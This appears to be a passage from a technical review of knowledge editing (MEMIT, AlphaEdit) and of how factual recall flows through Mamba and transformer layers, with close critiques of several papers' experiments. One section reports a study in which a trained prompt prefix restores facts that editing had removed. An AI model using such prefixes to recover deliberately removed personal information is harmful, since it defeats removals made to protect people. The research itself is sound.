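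MEMIT makes many edits at once and spreads each over several layers. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) describes how MEMIT picks a range of layers and uses gradient descent to find a residual state for the last subject token, at the top of the range, that makes the model give the new answer. MEMIT then assigns each layer in the range an equal share of the remaining gap between the current state and that target, and changes the layer's $W_{down}$ to write that share.

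MEMIT also degrades when the edits arrive in sequence, as the bottom row of the GPT-J table shows. Liu and colleagues traced this to the size of the edited matrix. Ignore the covariance for simplicity and let $v_{old} = Wk_*$. An edit then changes the squared norm of the matrix (the sum of its squared entries) by a simple amount:

$$\|W_n\|^2 = \|W_{n-1}\|^2 + \frac{\|v_*\|^2 - \|v_{old}\|^2}{\|k_*\|^2}$$

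The two-dimensional example from ROME's derivation shows this. $W$ is diagonal with entries 2 and 1, so its squared norm is 5. Jordan's key has length 1, his old value (2, 0) has squared length 4, and his new value (0, 3) has squared length 9. The edited matrix has columns (0, 3) and (0, 1), so its squared norm is 10, which equals 5 + 9 − 4.

The matrix's norm grows whenever the new value is longer than the one it replaces, and in practice the values get longer as the norm grows. Liu and colleagues show that this feedback makes the norm grow exponentially with the number of edits, and their measurements in Llama 3 and GPT-J closely fit an exponential. Even slow growth becomes a problem after many edits. If each edit added 0.05% to the squared norm (an invented rate), 10,000 edits would multiply it by about 148.

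To fix this, they measured the typical length of $v_*$ on the unedited model and rescaled every later $v_*$ to that length. They then ran each method through all 20,877 COUNTERFACT edits on Llama 3, one at a time.

| Llama 3 | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.2 | 9.4 | 89.8 |
| MEMIT | 51.0 | 51.0 | 49.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 66.3 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
| With rescaled values | 98.0 | 82.7 | 60.4 |

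MEMIT's scores are what a model would get if its output didn't depend on the prompt. On zsRE, a question-answering dataset where the model has to produce the answer itself, MEMIT's efficacy was 0.95%, which shows the damage to the model better than a score of 51 does. Rescaling prevents the collapse, but specificity still drops by about 29 points.

*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) finds a different fault in how people run MEMIT in sequence. The usual update protects a sample of old keys but not the keys of earlier edits, so a later edit can overwrite them. The paper adds those keys to the matrix that the update protects, which makes sequential editing equivalent to making all the edits in one batch, and tests the equivalence over 10,000 edits to Qwen3-8B. If that is right, some of the damage from long sequences came from leaving out those keys and not from a limit on what the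 matrix can hold.

### How far AlphaEdit's guarantee goes

AlphaEdit collects the keys it should preserve in a matrix $K_0$ and builds its projection $P$ from the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^T$ whose eigenvalues are practically zero. These eigenvectors span the directions in which the preserved keys have almost no component. Since $P$ maps every preserved key to zero, the update cannot change the output for those keys. Another term in the objective protects facts edited in earlier rounds.

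Suppose the preserved keys are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so that $P$ keeps only the third coordinate, and the new key is (0.6, 0, 0.8). Without regularization, the row of the correction is (0, 0, 1.25). The new key receives the whole change (1.25 × 0.8 = 1) and the preserved keys receive none. A neighbouring key (0.6, 0, 0.4) that is missing from $K_0$ still receives half. If the new key's third coordinate were only 0.1, the row would need an entry of 10. The closer a new key lies to the span of the preserved keys, the larger the correction must be, and the more it magnifies any error in $P$. $P$ always has some error because $K_0$ is a finite sample. According to *FedAlphaEdit* (2026), researchers have measured the resulting unintended changes and found that they accumulate over successive edits.

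The original evaluation of AlphaEdit stopped at 3,000 successive edits. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) later scored it after 10,000. Suresh and Hariharan confirmed that it holds up at 3,000 edits, then continued to 10,000. At 5,000 edits, efficacy, generalization and specificity were all between 46 and 52 in each of their four models. Llama 3 8B's F1 score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 after 10,000 edits.

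In their results, GPT-J's efficacy was 99.8 at 2,000 edits, 48.3 at 5,000 and 97.8 at 10,000, and the middle figure looks wrong. A score near 50 on all three measures would mean that GPT-J had stopped responding to its prompts, yet its performance on general language tasks declined only gradually over the same edits. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real or an artefact of the evaluation, but an artefact at 5,000 seems more likely.

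In tests on models outside the original study, AlphaEdit worked on Qwen2.5 3B and the small Llama 3.2 models and failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2. The Phi-3 failure is weak evidence about editing, because the model scored 46, 45 and 54 before any edit, so the test itself was probably not working. The Gemma-2 failure is more informative. Gemma-2 normalises the output of each MLP before adding it to the residual state, so the later layers do not receive the edited matrix's output unchanged.

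### Recovering the old answer

A rank-one edit adds a correction to the original weights, so the old output returns if a key's share $\alpha$ falls to zero. Any text before the subject can change its key, so in principle a prompt could undo an edit.

Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, found that a single trained prefix can bring back a model's original answers after editing. They edited GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B with MEMIT, AlphaEdit and three other methods, and trained a prefix of 16 vectors to restore the original answers to 1,000 edited facts. When they placed the same prefix before 1,000 other edited facts, the model's top prediction matched that of the unedited model in 80% of cases on average. When they restricted the prefix to ordinary text, which anyone could type, the figure was 49%.

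They also measured how much the MEMIT correction contributed at the subject's last token. With the prefix in place, it shrank by 82% in GPT-2 XL, 87% in GPT-J and 64% in Llama 3, as a falling $\alpha$ would produce. This shrinkage can't fully explain why the prefix recovers old facts, because the correction shrank about as much for facts that the prefix failed to recover. The prefix also raised the share of facts that unedited models recalled correctly from 35.8% to 55.1%, so part of its effect may be to encourage factual answers in general. Either way, an edit can have a high efficacy score while the old fact remains in the weights. This matters most when an edit is meant to remove something, such as personal information.

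### What would change in Mamba

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a test of MEMIT, AlphaEdit or long sequences of edits on Mamba, Mamba-2 or a hybrid. Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) mention both ROME and MEMIT in the one-line description of their released code, but they report only ROME in their paper.

$W_o$ is the natural matrix to edit with MEMIT in Mamba, both because it gave the best ROME scores and because it is the only one of the three matrices whose output goes straight into the residual state. MEMIT divides the required change in that state among the layers. The outputs of $W_a$ and $W_g$ pass through nonlinear steps first, so each layer would need its own search for a value that produces its share of the change.

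The key for $W_o$ would complicate MEMIT's edits across a range of layers. The key is the product $s \otimes g$, and an edit in a lower layer can change both factors in the layers above. If the edit raises an entry of $s$ and the matching entry of $g$ by 10% each, that entry of the key rises by 21%. MEMIT would have to compute each layer's key after editing the layers below, or its corrections would be slightly inaccurate.

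Growth in the norm of $W_o$ becomes a problem over long sequences of edits. The growth formula divides by the squared length of the key, $s \otimes g$, which Mamba-1 does not normalise. For the same change in value, a subject whose key is half as long therefore adds four times as much to the squared norm of $W_o$. Rescaling $v_*$ alone would not remove this difference between subjects. Mamba-2 normalises the key just before $W_o$, which should even out the lengths. Because this normalisation comes before the edited matrix, it should not cause the trouble that Gemma-2 has with its normalised outputs.

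If a Mamba channel's gate is nearly closed on ordinary text, the channel's value is near zero in almost every sampled key. AlphaEdit would therefore treat the channel as an unused direction, and its projection would direct edits into it. Those edits would look harmless on the sample but would affect any rare subject that opens the gate, and the gate may be closed on ordinary text because the channel is used for such subjects. A sample of keys from many rare subjects would be a better basis for $K_0$ in Mamba than one from random text.

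Prompting might also recover old answers more easily from a model with an edited $W_o$ than from a transformer with an edited MLP. The recurrence mixes earlier text into $s$, so a prefix can change the key within the edited block as well as through the blocks below it. A transformer's MLP key can also depend on earlier text through attention in the same layer, so the difference may be small. The test that Baser and colleagues ran would measure it, since it needs only the edited model, the original model and a set of edited facts.

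## Blocking information between tokens

Activation patching showed that the information Mamba uses to answer is at the last subject token ("Jordan") up to about layer 46, and at the end of the prompt ("played") in later layers. It did not show how the information gets from one token to the other. In Mamba, only the Conv+SSM path connects the two tokens, so researchers can block that path in a few layers, which they call a knockout, and see whether the answer gets worse.

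### Knockout in transformers

A transformer's attention head scores every pair of tokens, then applies a softmax, which turns each attending token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. To stop information from moving from "Jordan" to "played" in a layer, Geva and colleagues set that pair's score to minus infinity in every head, which makes the weight exactly zero. Because information could have moved between the two tokens in an earlier layer, they blocked a window of neighbouring layers at once, nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J.

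The order of events in the transformer account, with the relation first and the subject second, comes from these experiments. Geva and colleagues also tested which subject token the model uses by blocking all but one. Leaving the last subject token open usually preserved the prediction. Otherwise, the right answer typically lost 50% to 100% of its probability.

Blocking the first token of the prompt also hurt predictions, whatever the token was. When Geva and colleagues left the first token unblocked, the largest drop from blocking the subject shrank from 60% to 40%. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, the drop from blocking the relation was less than 5% instead of about 20%. Much of the original effect therefore came from the token's position rather than from the fact being recalled.

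### Attention weights inside a recurrence

Mamba has no scores to mask, but the factor that multiplies each earlier $c_k$ in the unrolled recurrence behaves rather like an attention weight. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, treat it as one:

$$\alpha_{q,k} = C_q \Big(\prod_{i=k+1}^{q} \bar A_i\Big) \bar B_k$$

They compare $C_q$ to an attention query and $\bar B_k$ to a key. Each channel has its own table of weights, so one layer of Mamba-2.8b has 5,120 tables, while a Pythia-2.8b layer has 32, one for each head.

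On this view, a knockout in Mamba sets $\alpha_{q,k}$ to zero in every channel. The simplified channel from the description of the Mamba block, with one state number, $A=-1$ and $B=1$, illustrates the effect. Here $C=1$ as well, each word is one token, and the step sizes are invented.

| | Michael | Jordan | professionally | played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step size $\Delta$ | 0.5 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
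| Weight when the model reads "played" | 0.044 | 0.708 | 0.086 | 0.095 |
| After zeroing the weight of "Jordan" | 0.044 | 0 | 0.086 | 0.095 |
| After a softmax rescales the other three | 0.194 | 0 | 0.383 | 0.423 |

The last row shows what would happen in a transformer head with the same relative weights. Softmax weights must add up to 1, so masking "Jordan" increases the weights "played" gives to the other tokens. Mamba has no softmax, so the other weights don't change and "played" just receives less information.

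Zeroing the weight of "Jordan" also leaves some of its influence on the recurrence in place. The large step size at "Jordan" erases most of the channel's record of "Michael". With a step size of 0.1 at "Jordan", the weight of "Michael" would be 0.29 instead of 0.044. The erasure remains after the knockout because it is part of the weight of "Michael".

### The convolution leak

The more serious problem comes before the recurrence. The weights $\alpha$ apply to the states $c$, and a convolution has already mixed neighbouring tokens into each $c$. For one channel with filter values $f_0$ to $f_3$, and leaving out the constant term,

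$$c_i = \mathrm{SiLU}\big(f_0 a_i + f_1 a_{i-1} + f_2 a_{i-2} + f_3 a_{i-3}\big)$$

The value of $a$ at "Jordan" enters $c$ at "Jordan" and at the next three tokens. Zeroing the weight from "Jordan" to "played" removes only the copy in $c$ at "Jordan". The other three still reach "played", and one of them may be in $c$ at "played".

How much information gets through depends on where the channel writes. The example below uses filter values of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0, and ignores SiLU for now. The first channel is the one from the previous table, and the second is the same channel with the step sizes at "Jordan" and "professionally" swapped.

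| Route from $a$ at "Jordan" to $s$ at "played" | Channel that writes at "Jordan" | Channel that writes at "professionally" |
|---|---|---|
| through $c$ at "Jordan" | 0.354 | 0.006 |
| through $c$ at "professionally" | 0.026 | 0.235 |
| through $c$ at "played" | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Share that survives the knockout | 11% | 98% |

In the second channel the knockout does almost nothing, although "Jordan" matters to the result.

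Channels of the second kind seem to exist in a real model. In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied a Mamba model with 370 million parameters and 48 layers. Their prompts name three friends who go somewhere together, then begin a second sentence in which two of them give an object to someone, so the answer is the third friend's name. Layer 39 was a bottleneck for the task. They replaced the four parts of that layer's convolution one at a time with values from a prompt with a different name. The part that brings in the previous token was the one that mattered, at the position just after the name. So the convolution moves each name forward by one token, and the recurrence reads it there.

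They confirmed this by editing the recurrence's input at the token after the name. Subtracting the average activation for one name and adding the average for another made the model prefer the new name in more than 95% of cases. Zeroing the weight that leads from the name's own token in layer 39 would have missed nearly all of this effect.

The task involves copying a name from the prompt, so the result doesn't prove that factual recall works the same way. For names of several tokens, the recurrence's state also seemed to pick up the name one token after its first token, which for "Michael Jordan" would be "Jordan". The shifted copy would then still fall inside the subject, so blocking all the subject tokens would block it too.

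Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also found that the part of the convolution that looks three tokens back is always zero in this model, probably because of a bug in its training code. Information therefore leaks only two tokens ahead instead of three. If the bug is in the shared training code, Mamba-2.8b may have the same gap, and a prompt with three or more words after the subject's name would be safer than the formula suggests.

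### Why the leak is hard to subtract

Sen Sharma and colleagues considered also subtracting the part of each later $c$ that comes from "Jordan", but judged this difficult because SiLU is applied after the sum. Suppose "Jordan" contributes 1 to the sum at "professionally". If "professionally" itself also contributes 1, removing "Jordan" changes $c$ from 1.76 to 0.73, a difference of 1.03. If "professionally" contributes −1, removing "Jordan" changes $c$ from 0 to −0.27, a difference of only 0.27. The amount to subtract therefore depends on what else is in the sum.

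A convention can settle the matter. Zimerman, Ali and Wolf (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, use the fact that SiLU multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1, the sigmoid of that input. If one holds this number fixed, the block becomes linear in its inputs, and its behaviour fits in a single table of weights:

$$H = W'\,\alpha\,Z\,M$$

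Here $M$ is the convolution written as a matrix, $Z$ holds the fixed sigmoid values, $\alpha$ is the recurrence and $W'$ is the gate. An entry of $\alpha Z M$ gives the total weight from $a_k$ to $s_q$ over all routes, including the leaks. In the two cases above, the share of "Jordan" would be 0.88 and 0.50 instead of 1.03 and 0.27. These figures are reasonable, but they assume the sigmoid values stay fixed, and a real removal would change them.

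Zimerman and colleagues also tested how much each part of the formula matters in a Mamba model for images, using the weights to mark which pixels belong to the main object in a picture. The full formula got 79.6% of pixels right, compared with 75.1% without the gate and 70.0% without the convolution, the worst of all the versions they tried. Although the model and data are of a different kind, this result is a reason not to treat the convolution as a minor detail. Their formula for Mamba-2 contains the same matrix $M$, so the newer version has the leak as well.

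### Cutting a token off from everything after it

Sen Sharma and colleagues first tried the direct method on Mamba-2.8b, subtracting only the contribution of $c_k$ from $s_q$. The model could often still refer to the blocked token, both when copying text and when recalling facts. They give no figures for this, but the leak would cause it.

They then chose a blunter intervention that acts before the convolution. At the token they wanted to block, they replaced $a_k$, the output of $W_a$, with an average of $a$ over 10,000 tokens of WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. No copy of the original $a_k$ remains for the convolution to spread. They did this in windows of ten layers, on 700 facts from the same six relations as in the patching experiments, and measured the relative change in the probability of the right answer:

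$$\frac{p_{\text{blocked}}(o) - p(o)}{p(o)}$$

Blocking the non-subject tokens, which express the relation, lowered the probability by up to 50% in the early-to-middle layers. Blocking the subject tokens lowered it in two separate regions, the earliest layers and windows around layers 43 to 48. The early drop is expected, because the model has to combine the pieces of a name before it can identify the subject. Sen Sharma and colleagues conclude from the later drop that the layers in that region carry critical information about the subject to later tokens.

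This fills a gap left by the severing experiment, which could not show that the path carries anything from "Jordan". Here the experimenters changed what the subject tokens send out and left the last token alone. Each window spans ten layers, so the windows around layers 43 to 48 together cover about layers 38 to 53. All of them contain layers 44 to 47, so those are the best candidates.

Blocking only the last subject token had little effect in the earliest layers, presumably because later layers can make up for the loss. It did the most damage around layers 20 and 21. Above layer 30, the effect followed the same curve as blocking the whole subject, but was weaker. Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest that the last token does not always hold all the information about the subject. In "Eiffel Tower", for example, the tokens that spell "Eiffel" carry more information than "Tower" does.

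They interpret the dip at layers 20 and 21 as a sign that Mamba has normally recognised the subject by then. However, replacing $a_k$ also changes the token's own $s_k$, so the intervention both stops "Jordan" from informing later words and disrupts the block's own work at "Jordan". The severing experiment suggests that this disruption does occur at these depths, because freezing $s$ at the last subject token did damage there without affecting what later tokens could read.

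The same applies to the prompt-last token, which has no later tokens to pass information to, so blocking it can only test its effect on itself. Sen Sharma and colleagues also say they cannot make strong claims about that position's unique role, because blocking an earlier token damages every state between it and the end.

### Cutting single connections

Endy and colleagues returned to the method that Sen Sharma and colleagues had given up. They set the weights $\alpha_{q,k}$ to zero in every channel across windows of nine layers, where $q$ is the last token of the prompt and $k$ is any token in a chosen group. For Mamba-2, they had to rewrite the layer to build the table of weights explicitly, because the usual fast code never computes it. They found the same patterns whether they tested each model on the 672 prompts that all the models got right or on every prompt that model got right.

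Blocking information from the subject to the last token in the late-intermediate layers considerably lowered the probability of the correct answer. This happened in Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Falcon-Mamba at every size tested, and also in GPT-2, Llama 3 and Mistral.

The other groups of tokens gave results that differ by architecture.

- **Relation tokens.** GPT-2 depended strongly on them in the very early layers, and less and less after that. The Mamba models depended on them only in the later layers. In Mamba-1 and Falcon-Mamba, the probability of the right answer first fell and then rose sharply as the window moved up.
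- **The first token.** GPT-2 and nearly all the Llama and Mistral models lost probability when the last token could not read the first one. No Mamba model showed a clear effect. Endy and colleagues link this to earlier findings that the bias is stronger in attention that normalises its weights. That makes sense, as a softmax head with nothing to look up still has to put its weight somewhere.
- **The last token itself.** Cutting the last token's connection to itself made little difference in the transformers. In Mamba-1 and Falcon-Mamba it had a large effect in the final layers, and the probability of the right answer went up.

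Endy and colleagues repeated the experiments with windows from 1 to 15 layers. Larger windows gave bigger and smoother effects, while small ones gave short spikes at particular layers. The subject effect stayed in the late-intermediate layers at every window size. With smaller windows, the results for the small Mamba models also looked more like those for the large ones, which supports the suspicion that a nine-layer window is too wide for a model with only 24 layers. Some effects are hard to see without a wide window. In GPT-2, the dependence on the first token was barely visible when the researchers blocked one layer at a time, and Geva and colleagues had seen the same with relation tokens in that model.

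### The rise in the last layer

When Endy and colleagues blocked information from passing from the last token to itself in the last nine layers of Mamba-1, the probability of the right answer rose to nearly 1, whether it had been high or low before. By blocking one layer at a time, they traced the effect to the last layer. They called the result surprising and left the explanation to future work.

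The choice of prompts allows a simpler explanation than the final layer interfering with factual recall. The right answer is already the model's top prediction for all 672 prompts, so anything that makes the model more confident in its top prediction, right or wrong, will look like better recall. For example, if the three leading words have scores of 3, 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 0.67. An intervention that multiplies all the scores by 5 raises that probability to 0.99 without adding any factual knowledge.

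A simple test would be to repeat the knockout on prompts that Mamba gets wrong. If the probability of the wrong answer also rises to nearly 1, then the last layer partly keeps predictions from becoming too sharp. The outcome matters for Endy and colleagues' suggestion that one could adjust Mamba's final layer to change its use of language without losing factual accuracy. A change that sharpened every prediction would also make the model's mistakes more confident.

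The measure also gives more weight to rises than to falls. A probability can fall by at most 100%, but a rise from 0.2 to 1 is a gain of 400%. If the curves average the relative changes of individual prompts, four prompts that each lose half their probability and one that gains 400% would average to a gain of 40%. The late rise after blocking the relation tokens could come from a minority of prompts in this way. A plot of individual prompts, like the one the researchers give for the last token, would show whether it does.

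### Where the two studies agree

| | Sen Sharma and colleagues | Endy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | replace $a$ at the blocked tokens with its average | set the weights from the blocked tokens to the last token to zero |
| Who loses the information | every later token, and the blocked token's own $s$ | the last token only |
| What still gets through | the blocked token's residual state, to layers above the window | copies that the convolution has spread to the next tokens |
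| Window | 10 layers | 9 layers |
| Facts | 700 from RELATIONS | 672 from COUNTERFACT |
| Blocking the subject hurts | in the earliest layers and around layers 43 to 48 | in the late-intermediate layers |
| Blocking the relation hurts | in the early-to-middle layers | in the later layers |

The studies agree well about the subject tokens. Layers 43 to 48 of 64 are at 67% to 75% of Mamba-2.8b's depth, and Endy and colleagues place the band of sensitivity around the subject tokens at roughly 70%. The match is a little looser than these percentages imply, because Endy and colleagues label a window by its first layer and Sen Sharma and colleagues label it by its middle. A nine-layer window that starts at 70% of the depth runs from about layer 45 to layer 53, so its middle is at layer 49. The two sets of windows still overlap in layers 45 to 47, where patching found that the answer stops depending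 on the state at "Jordan". Three methods with different weaknesses therefore identify the same few layers, which makes this the best-supported result about how facts move in Mamba.

Only the study by Sen Sharma and colleagues finds early damage from blocking the subject. This is compatible with the results of Endy and colleagues, because the first study's intervention stops information from passing from "Michael" to "Jordan", while the second's still lets it pass between the subject tokens.

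The studies disagree about the relation tokens. Sen Sharma and colleagues find an effect in the early-to-middle layers and conclude that Mamba resembles GPT, while Endy and colleagues find one only in the later layers and conclude that Mamba differs from GPT. This may again be partly because the interventions cut different connections. Relation tokens could pass information to each other in early layers, and the last token could receive it in later ones.

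The leak could also explain this result. The words that state the relation often come right before the end of the prompt, as "professionally" does, so the convolution at the last token can reach them. Zeroing the weight from "professionally" to "played" leaves a copy of "professionally" inside the $c$ of "played", which the model can still use. Endy and colleagues would then miss an early effect of the relation even if it existed. The finding that Mamba uses the relation later than GPT-2 does is therefore much less certain than the finding about the subject.

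### Is single-connection knockout sound?

Endy and colleagues reply to the earlier objection by saying that a natural implementation reproduces the patterns that transformers show. The objection is about the convolution and the SiLU that follows it, but they describe it as being about the convolution and softmax layers. Mamba's recurrence has no softmax. In their limitations, they also list the convolution with the gate as an operation that treats each token separately. The gate does, but the convolution mixes tokens, which is the source of the difficulty.

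Their reply is still good for the subject. A leak lets information through, so it should usually make an effect look smaller than it is. If blocking the subject does serious damage despite the leak, the blocked connections were important. Blocking all the subject tokens together also limits the problem, since only information copied past the end of the name can escape. Blocking could still do damage when the connections don't matter, because removing one term from a sum can leave the layer in a state that never occurs in normal use. But that would have to happen in the same layers in models with quite different designs.

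The reply does not work when knocking out nearby tokens changes nothing, because the connection may be unimportant or the information may have passed through the convolution instead. The main case is the missing early relation effect. The missing dependence on the first token is a safer finding, because in most prompts the first token is too far from the end for the convolution to reach. The experiments by Sen Sharma and colleagues instead tend to overstate a token's importance to the last token, because they cut more than one connection.

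One connection can be blocked exactly without splitting up the SiLU. In each layer of the window, the experimenter could run the Conv+SSM path twice, once as usual and once with the average in place of $a$ at "Jordan". The $s$ for the last token would come from the second run, and the $s$ for every other token from the first. "Played" would then get no information from "Jordan" within the layer, either through the convolution or through the step sizes, while "professionally" would still get it as usual. This requires one extra pass through the Conv+SSM path per blocked layer. Comparing the results with those of the simpler knockout on the same prompts would measure the leak in Mamba-2.8b and show whether the relation really arrives late.

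## Removing parts of the recurrent computation

A token knockout cuts a connection in all 5,120 channels of a Mamba-2.8b layer. It shows that the subject's information reaches the end of the prompt about 70% of the way up the model, but not which channels carry it. Endy and colleagues therefore sorted the channels by how long they retain information and knocked out one group at a time. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) instead disturbed the recurrent block's activations and measured how much worse the model became at predicting facts.

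### Sorting channels by how fast they forget

Write $r = e^{A}$ for the decay rate of one state number. At token $i$ the recurrence keeps a share $r^{\Delta_i}$ of the old state, so over a run of tokens it keeps

$$\prod_i r^{\Delta_i} = r^{\sum_i \Delta_i}$$

If every step size $\Delta_i$ is 1, then after ten tokens $0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$ of a signal with rate 0.99 remains, compared with $0.5^{10} \approx 0.001$ of a signal with rate 0.5.

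Each Mamba-1 channel has 16 rates, so Endy and colleagues rank the channels by the sum of their rates. They call the third with the largest sums context-dependent and the third with the smallest sums context-independent, and they leave out the middle third. In Mamba-2, each head has a single rate, so they rank whole heads.

They then repeated the knockout from the subject tokens to the last token, in the same nine-layer windows, but zeroed the weights in only one of the two groups of channels. Knocking out the context-dependent third did nearly as much damage as knocking out every channel, while knocking out the context-independent third did little or nothing. This held in Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Falcon-Mamba, and in the smaller versions of the first two.

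The two groups differ only when the subject tokens are blocked. When Endy and colleagues blocked the relation tokens, the first token or the last token's link to itself, both groups gave similar patterns. For the relation and last tokens, this may be because they are at or near the end of the prompt, so even a channel that decays quickly can still hold their information.

Endy and colleagues warn that the analysis "remains correlational and does not yet establish causation". The knockout is an intervention, so it does show that the answer depends on the information that the slow third of channels carries from the subject. The explanation for this remains correlational. Slow channels could matter because they retain information for longer, or because they differ from fast ones in some other way, and the experiment has no random third of channels for comparison.

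### What the ranking leaves out

The ranking uses the rates alone and ignores $\Delta$, which in practice is much smaller than 1. Mohan and colleagues put it at roughly 0.01 to 0.1. At a step size of 0.05, the two example rates look much more alike:

| Share left after ten tokens | Step size 1 | Step size 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Rate 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.995 |
| Rate 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.71 |

Summing the rates can also put channels in the wrong order. Suppose one channel has one state number with a rate of 0.99 and fifteen with a rate of 0.1, for a sum of 2.49, and another has all sixteen at 0.3, for a sum of 4.8. The second channel ranks higher, but after ten tokens at unit step size it has lost almost all of its signal, while the first still has 90% of the signal in one of its state numbers.

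These flaws probably don't undermine the result. Putting some channels in the wrong group should make the two groups look more alike, yet they came out very different. The ranking also reflects something the model learned, because every Mamba-1 channel starts training with the same 16 rates, which add up to 0.58.

Signal strength is a more serious alternative explanation. Bhattacharya (2026), in *An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models*, measured how much each state number contributes to its channel's output. This split is exact because the output is a plain sum over the channel's 16 state numbers. In Mamba-130M and Mamba-790M, the median energy (sum of squared contributions) of the slowest state numbers was more than ten times that of the fastest. If the same holds between channels, the slow third of channels carries a stronger signal, and removing it would do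 more damage whatever the prompt asked for.

Bhattacharya also found that which state numbers matter depends on the text. The test kept half of the state numbers and dropped the rest, choosing the half either once for all texts or separately for each passage after reading it. In the most affected layer of each model, the fixed choice gave about twice the error of the per-passage choice. The slowest-decaying state numbers moved in and out of the important half most often. A ranking by decay therefore identifies the state numbers that can hold "Jordan" until the end of the sentence, but the model may use a different subset of them for each prompt. The measurements used prose, code and technical text, so nobody has yet shown this for factual prompts.

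### Perturbing "delta-sensitive" subspaces

Mohan and colleagues worked with Mamba-130M, which has 24 layers and a residual state of 768 entries. They chose what to perturb in three steps:

1. For one layer, they computed the hidden attention weights between tokens, as Ali and colleagues had done, and reduced them to one importance weight per token, scaled from 0 to 1.
2. They used these weights to add up the layer's hidden states over all the tokens. The result is one vector of 768 entries per text.
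3. They recorded this vector over a large body of text and classed the entries that varied most as delta-sensitive.

A "subspace" here is a single entry of the vector, and the appendix lists them by number, from 0 to 767. The label also implies more than the procedure measures, because an entry can vary with the input without any contribution from $\Delta$.

Bhattacharya's experiments, which also included Mamba-130M, give a reason to doubt the link with $\Delta$. Freezing $\Delta$ at its average hardly affected how the important state numbers changed from text to text, but freezing $B$, which controls what each token writes into the state, nearly stopped the change. Keeping only the half of the state with the most $\Delta$ activity raised the model's perplexity from 12.4 to 52.5, while keeping only the half with the most energy raised it to 14.2.

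For the factual test, Mohan and colleagues perturbed the delta-sensitive subspaces and measured perplexity on prompts for nine relations, with GPT-2 Small as the transformer baseline. A perplexity of 44.6 means the model gives the correct tokens a geometric mean probability of about 1 in 45. The percentages below are calculated from their figures.

| Relation | Mamba before | Mamba after | Change | GPT-2 before | GPT-2 after | Change |
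|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 40.21 | 231.09 | +475% | 121.26 | 79.05 | −35% |
| Original network | 44.60 | 220.37 | +394% | 77.06 | 74.41 | −3% |
| Diplomatic relation | 15.39 | 52.41 | +241% | 31.29 | 24.81 | −21% |
| Member of | 9.46 | 24.95 | +164% | 15.54 | 9.76 | −37% |
| Country of origin | 125.77 | 286.78 | +128% | 138.64 | 168.64 | +22% |
| Record label | 77.30 | 176.15 | +128% | 189.60 | 188.07 | −1% |
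| Position on team | 29.68 | 63.08 | +113% | 142.04 | 170.06 | +20% |
| Subclass of | 71.01 | 139.47 | +96% | 110.27 | 103.79 | −6% |
| Continent | 35.22 | 51.46 | +46% | 66.07 | 36.49 | −45% |

Mohan and colleagues report that the perturbation raises Mamba's perplexity by 394.1% while the transformer's stays comparatively stable. They conclude that Mamba encodes knowledge in relatively few overlapping subspaces.

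### Checking the headline

The headline 394.1% rise in perplexity is for one relation, the original network of a television programme. Perplexity rises for all nine relations, but the mean rise is 198% and the median is 128%, about half the headline figure or less.

In the appendix, Mohan and colleagues give the same 394.1% as the effect of a different intervention, removing features found by a sparse autoencoder (a small network trained to rewrite activations as a few active features). Two interventions are unlikely to agree to four digits by chance, so they probably described one measurement in two ways. This leaves some doubt about what they perturbed.

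They also don't state, in the main text or the appendix, how many subspaces they perturbed in the factual test. The only count they give is for layer 20, where they class 668 of the 768 subspaces as delta-sensitive. If the factual test used all of those, it perturbed 87% of the layer's entries, which is not "relatively few". Even the 435 that did the most damage when removed one at a time make up 57%.

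Another appendix table also supports this. It compares the "knowledge subspaces", the sets of entries that Mamba uses for different facts. In the first layer, the sets for two facts shared 744 of the 768 entries on average when the facts had the same relation, and 749 when they had different relations. In the last layer, the averages were 483 and 468. Sets that contain nearly every entry give little information about where a fact is, and the overlap barely depends on whether two facts have the same relation.

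The results from layer 20 are also hard to reconcile. Removing its delta-sensitive subspaces raised next-token accuracy on ordinary text from 63.5% to 78.0%, while removing random ones lowered it to 50.0%. Mohan and colleagues take this as a sign that the layer passes information through too narrow a channel. If the factual test perturbed the same subspaces, they would have to be harmful for predicting ordinary text but essential for predicting facts. That is possible, but testing it requires measuring both kinds of prediction under the same perturbation.

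### The GPT-2 baseline

Mohan and colleagues trained their GPT-2 Small on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text with about 33,000 training samples, but they do not make clear whether they trained it from scratch or started from its released weights. Mamba-130M was trained on the Pile, which is vastly larger. If GPT-2 was trained from scratch, it would know few facts for the perturbation to disrupt. Its perplexity before the perturbation was higher than Mamba's on all nine relations, which is consistent with it being the weaker model.

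"Comparatively stable" is not quite right for GPT-2 either. Its perplexity fell for seven of the nine relations, by as much as 45%, so the perturbation usually improved its predictions. The model also has no $\Delta$, so if its subspaces were chosen the same way, "delta-sensitive" can only mean "high-variance" for GPT-2.

Mamba may also be more fragile in general. In the same appendix, a small change to a hidden state moved Mamba's output scores 4.3 times as much as GPT-2's, averaged over layers. A model that is more sensitive to perturbations will show larger increases in perplexity on factual prompts regardless of where it stores facts. Perturbing an equal number of random entries and also measuring perplexity on non-factual text would distinguish the two explanations. A small Pythia model would be a better baseline, since it was trained on the same text as Mamba.

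### Carrying a fact through the recurrence

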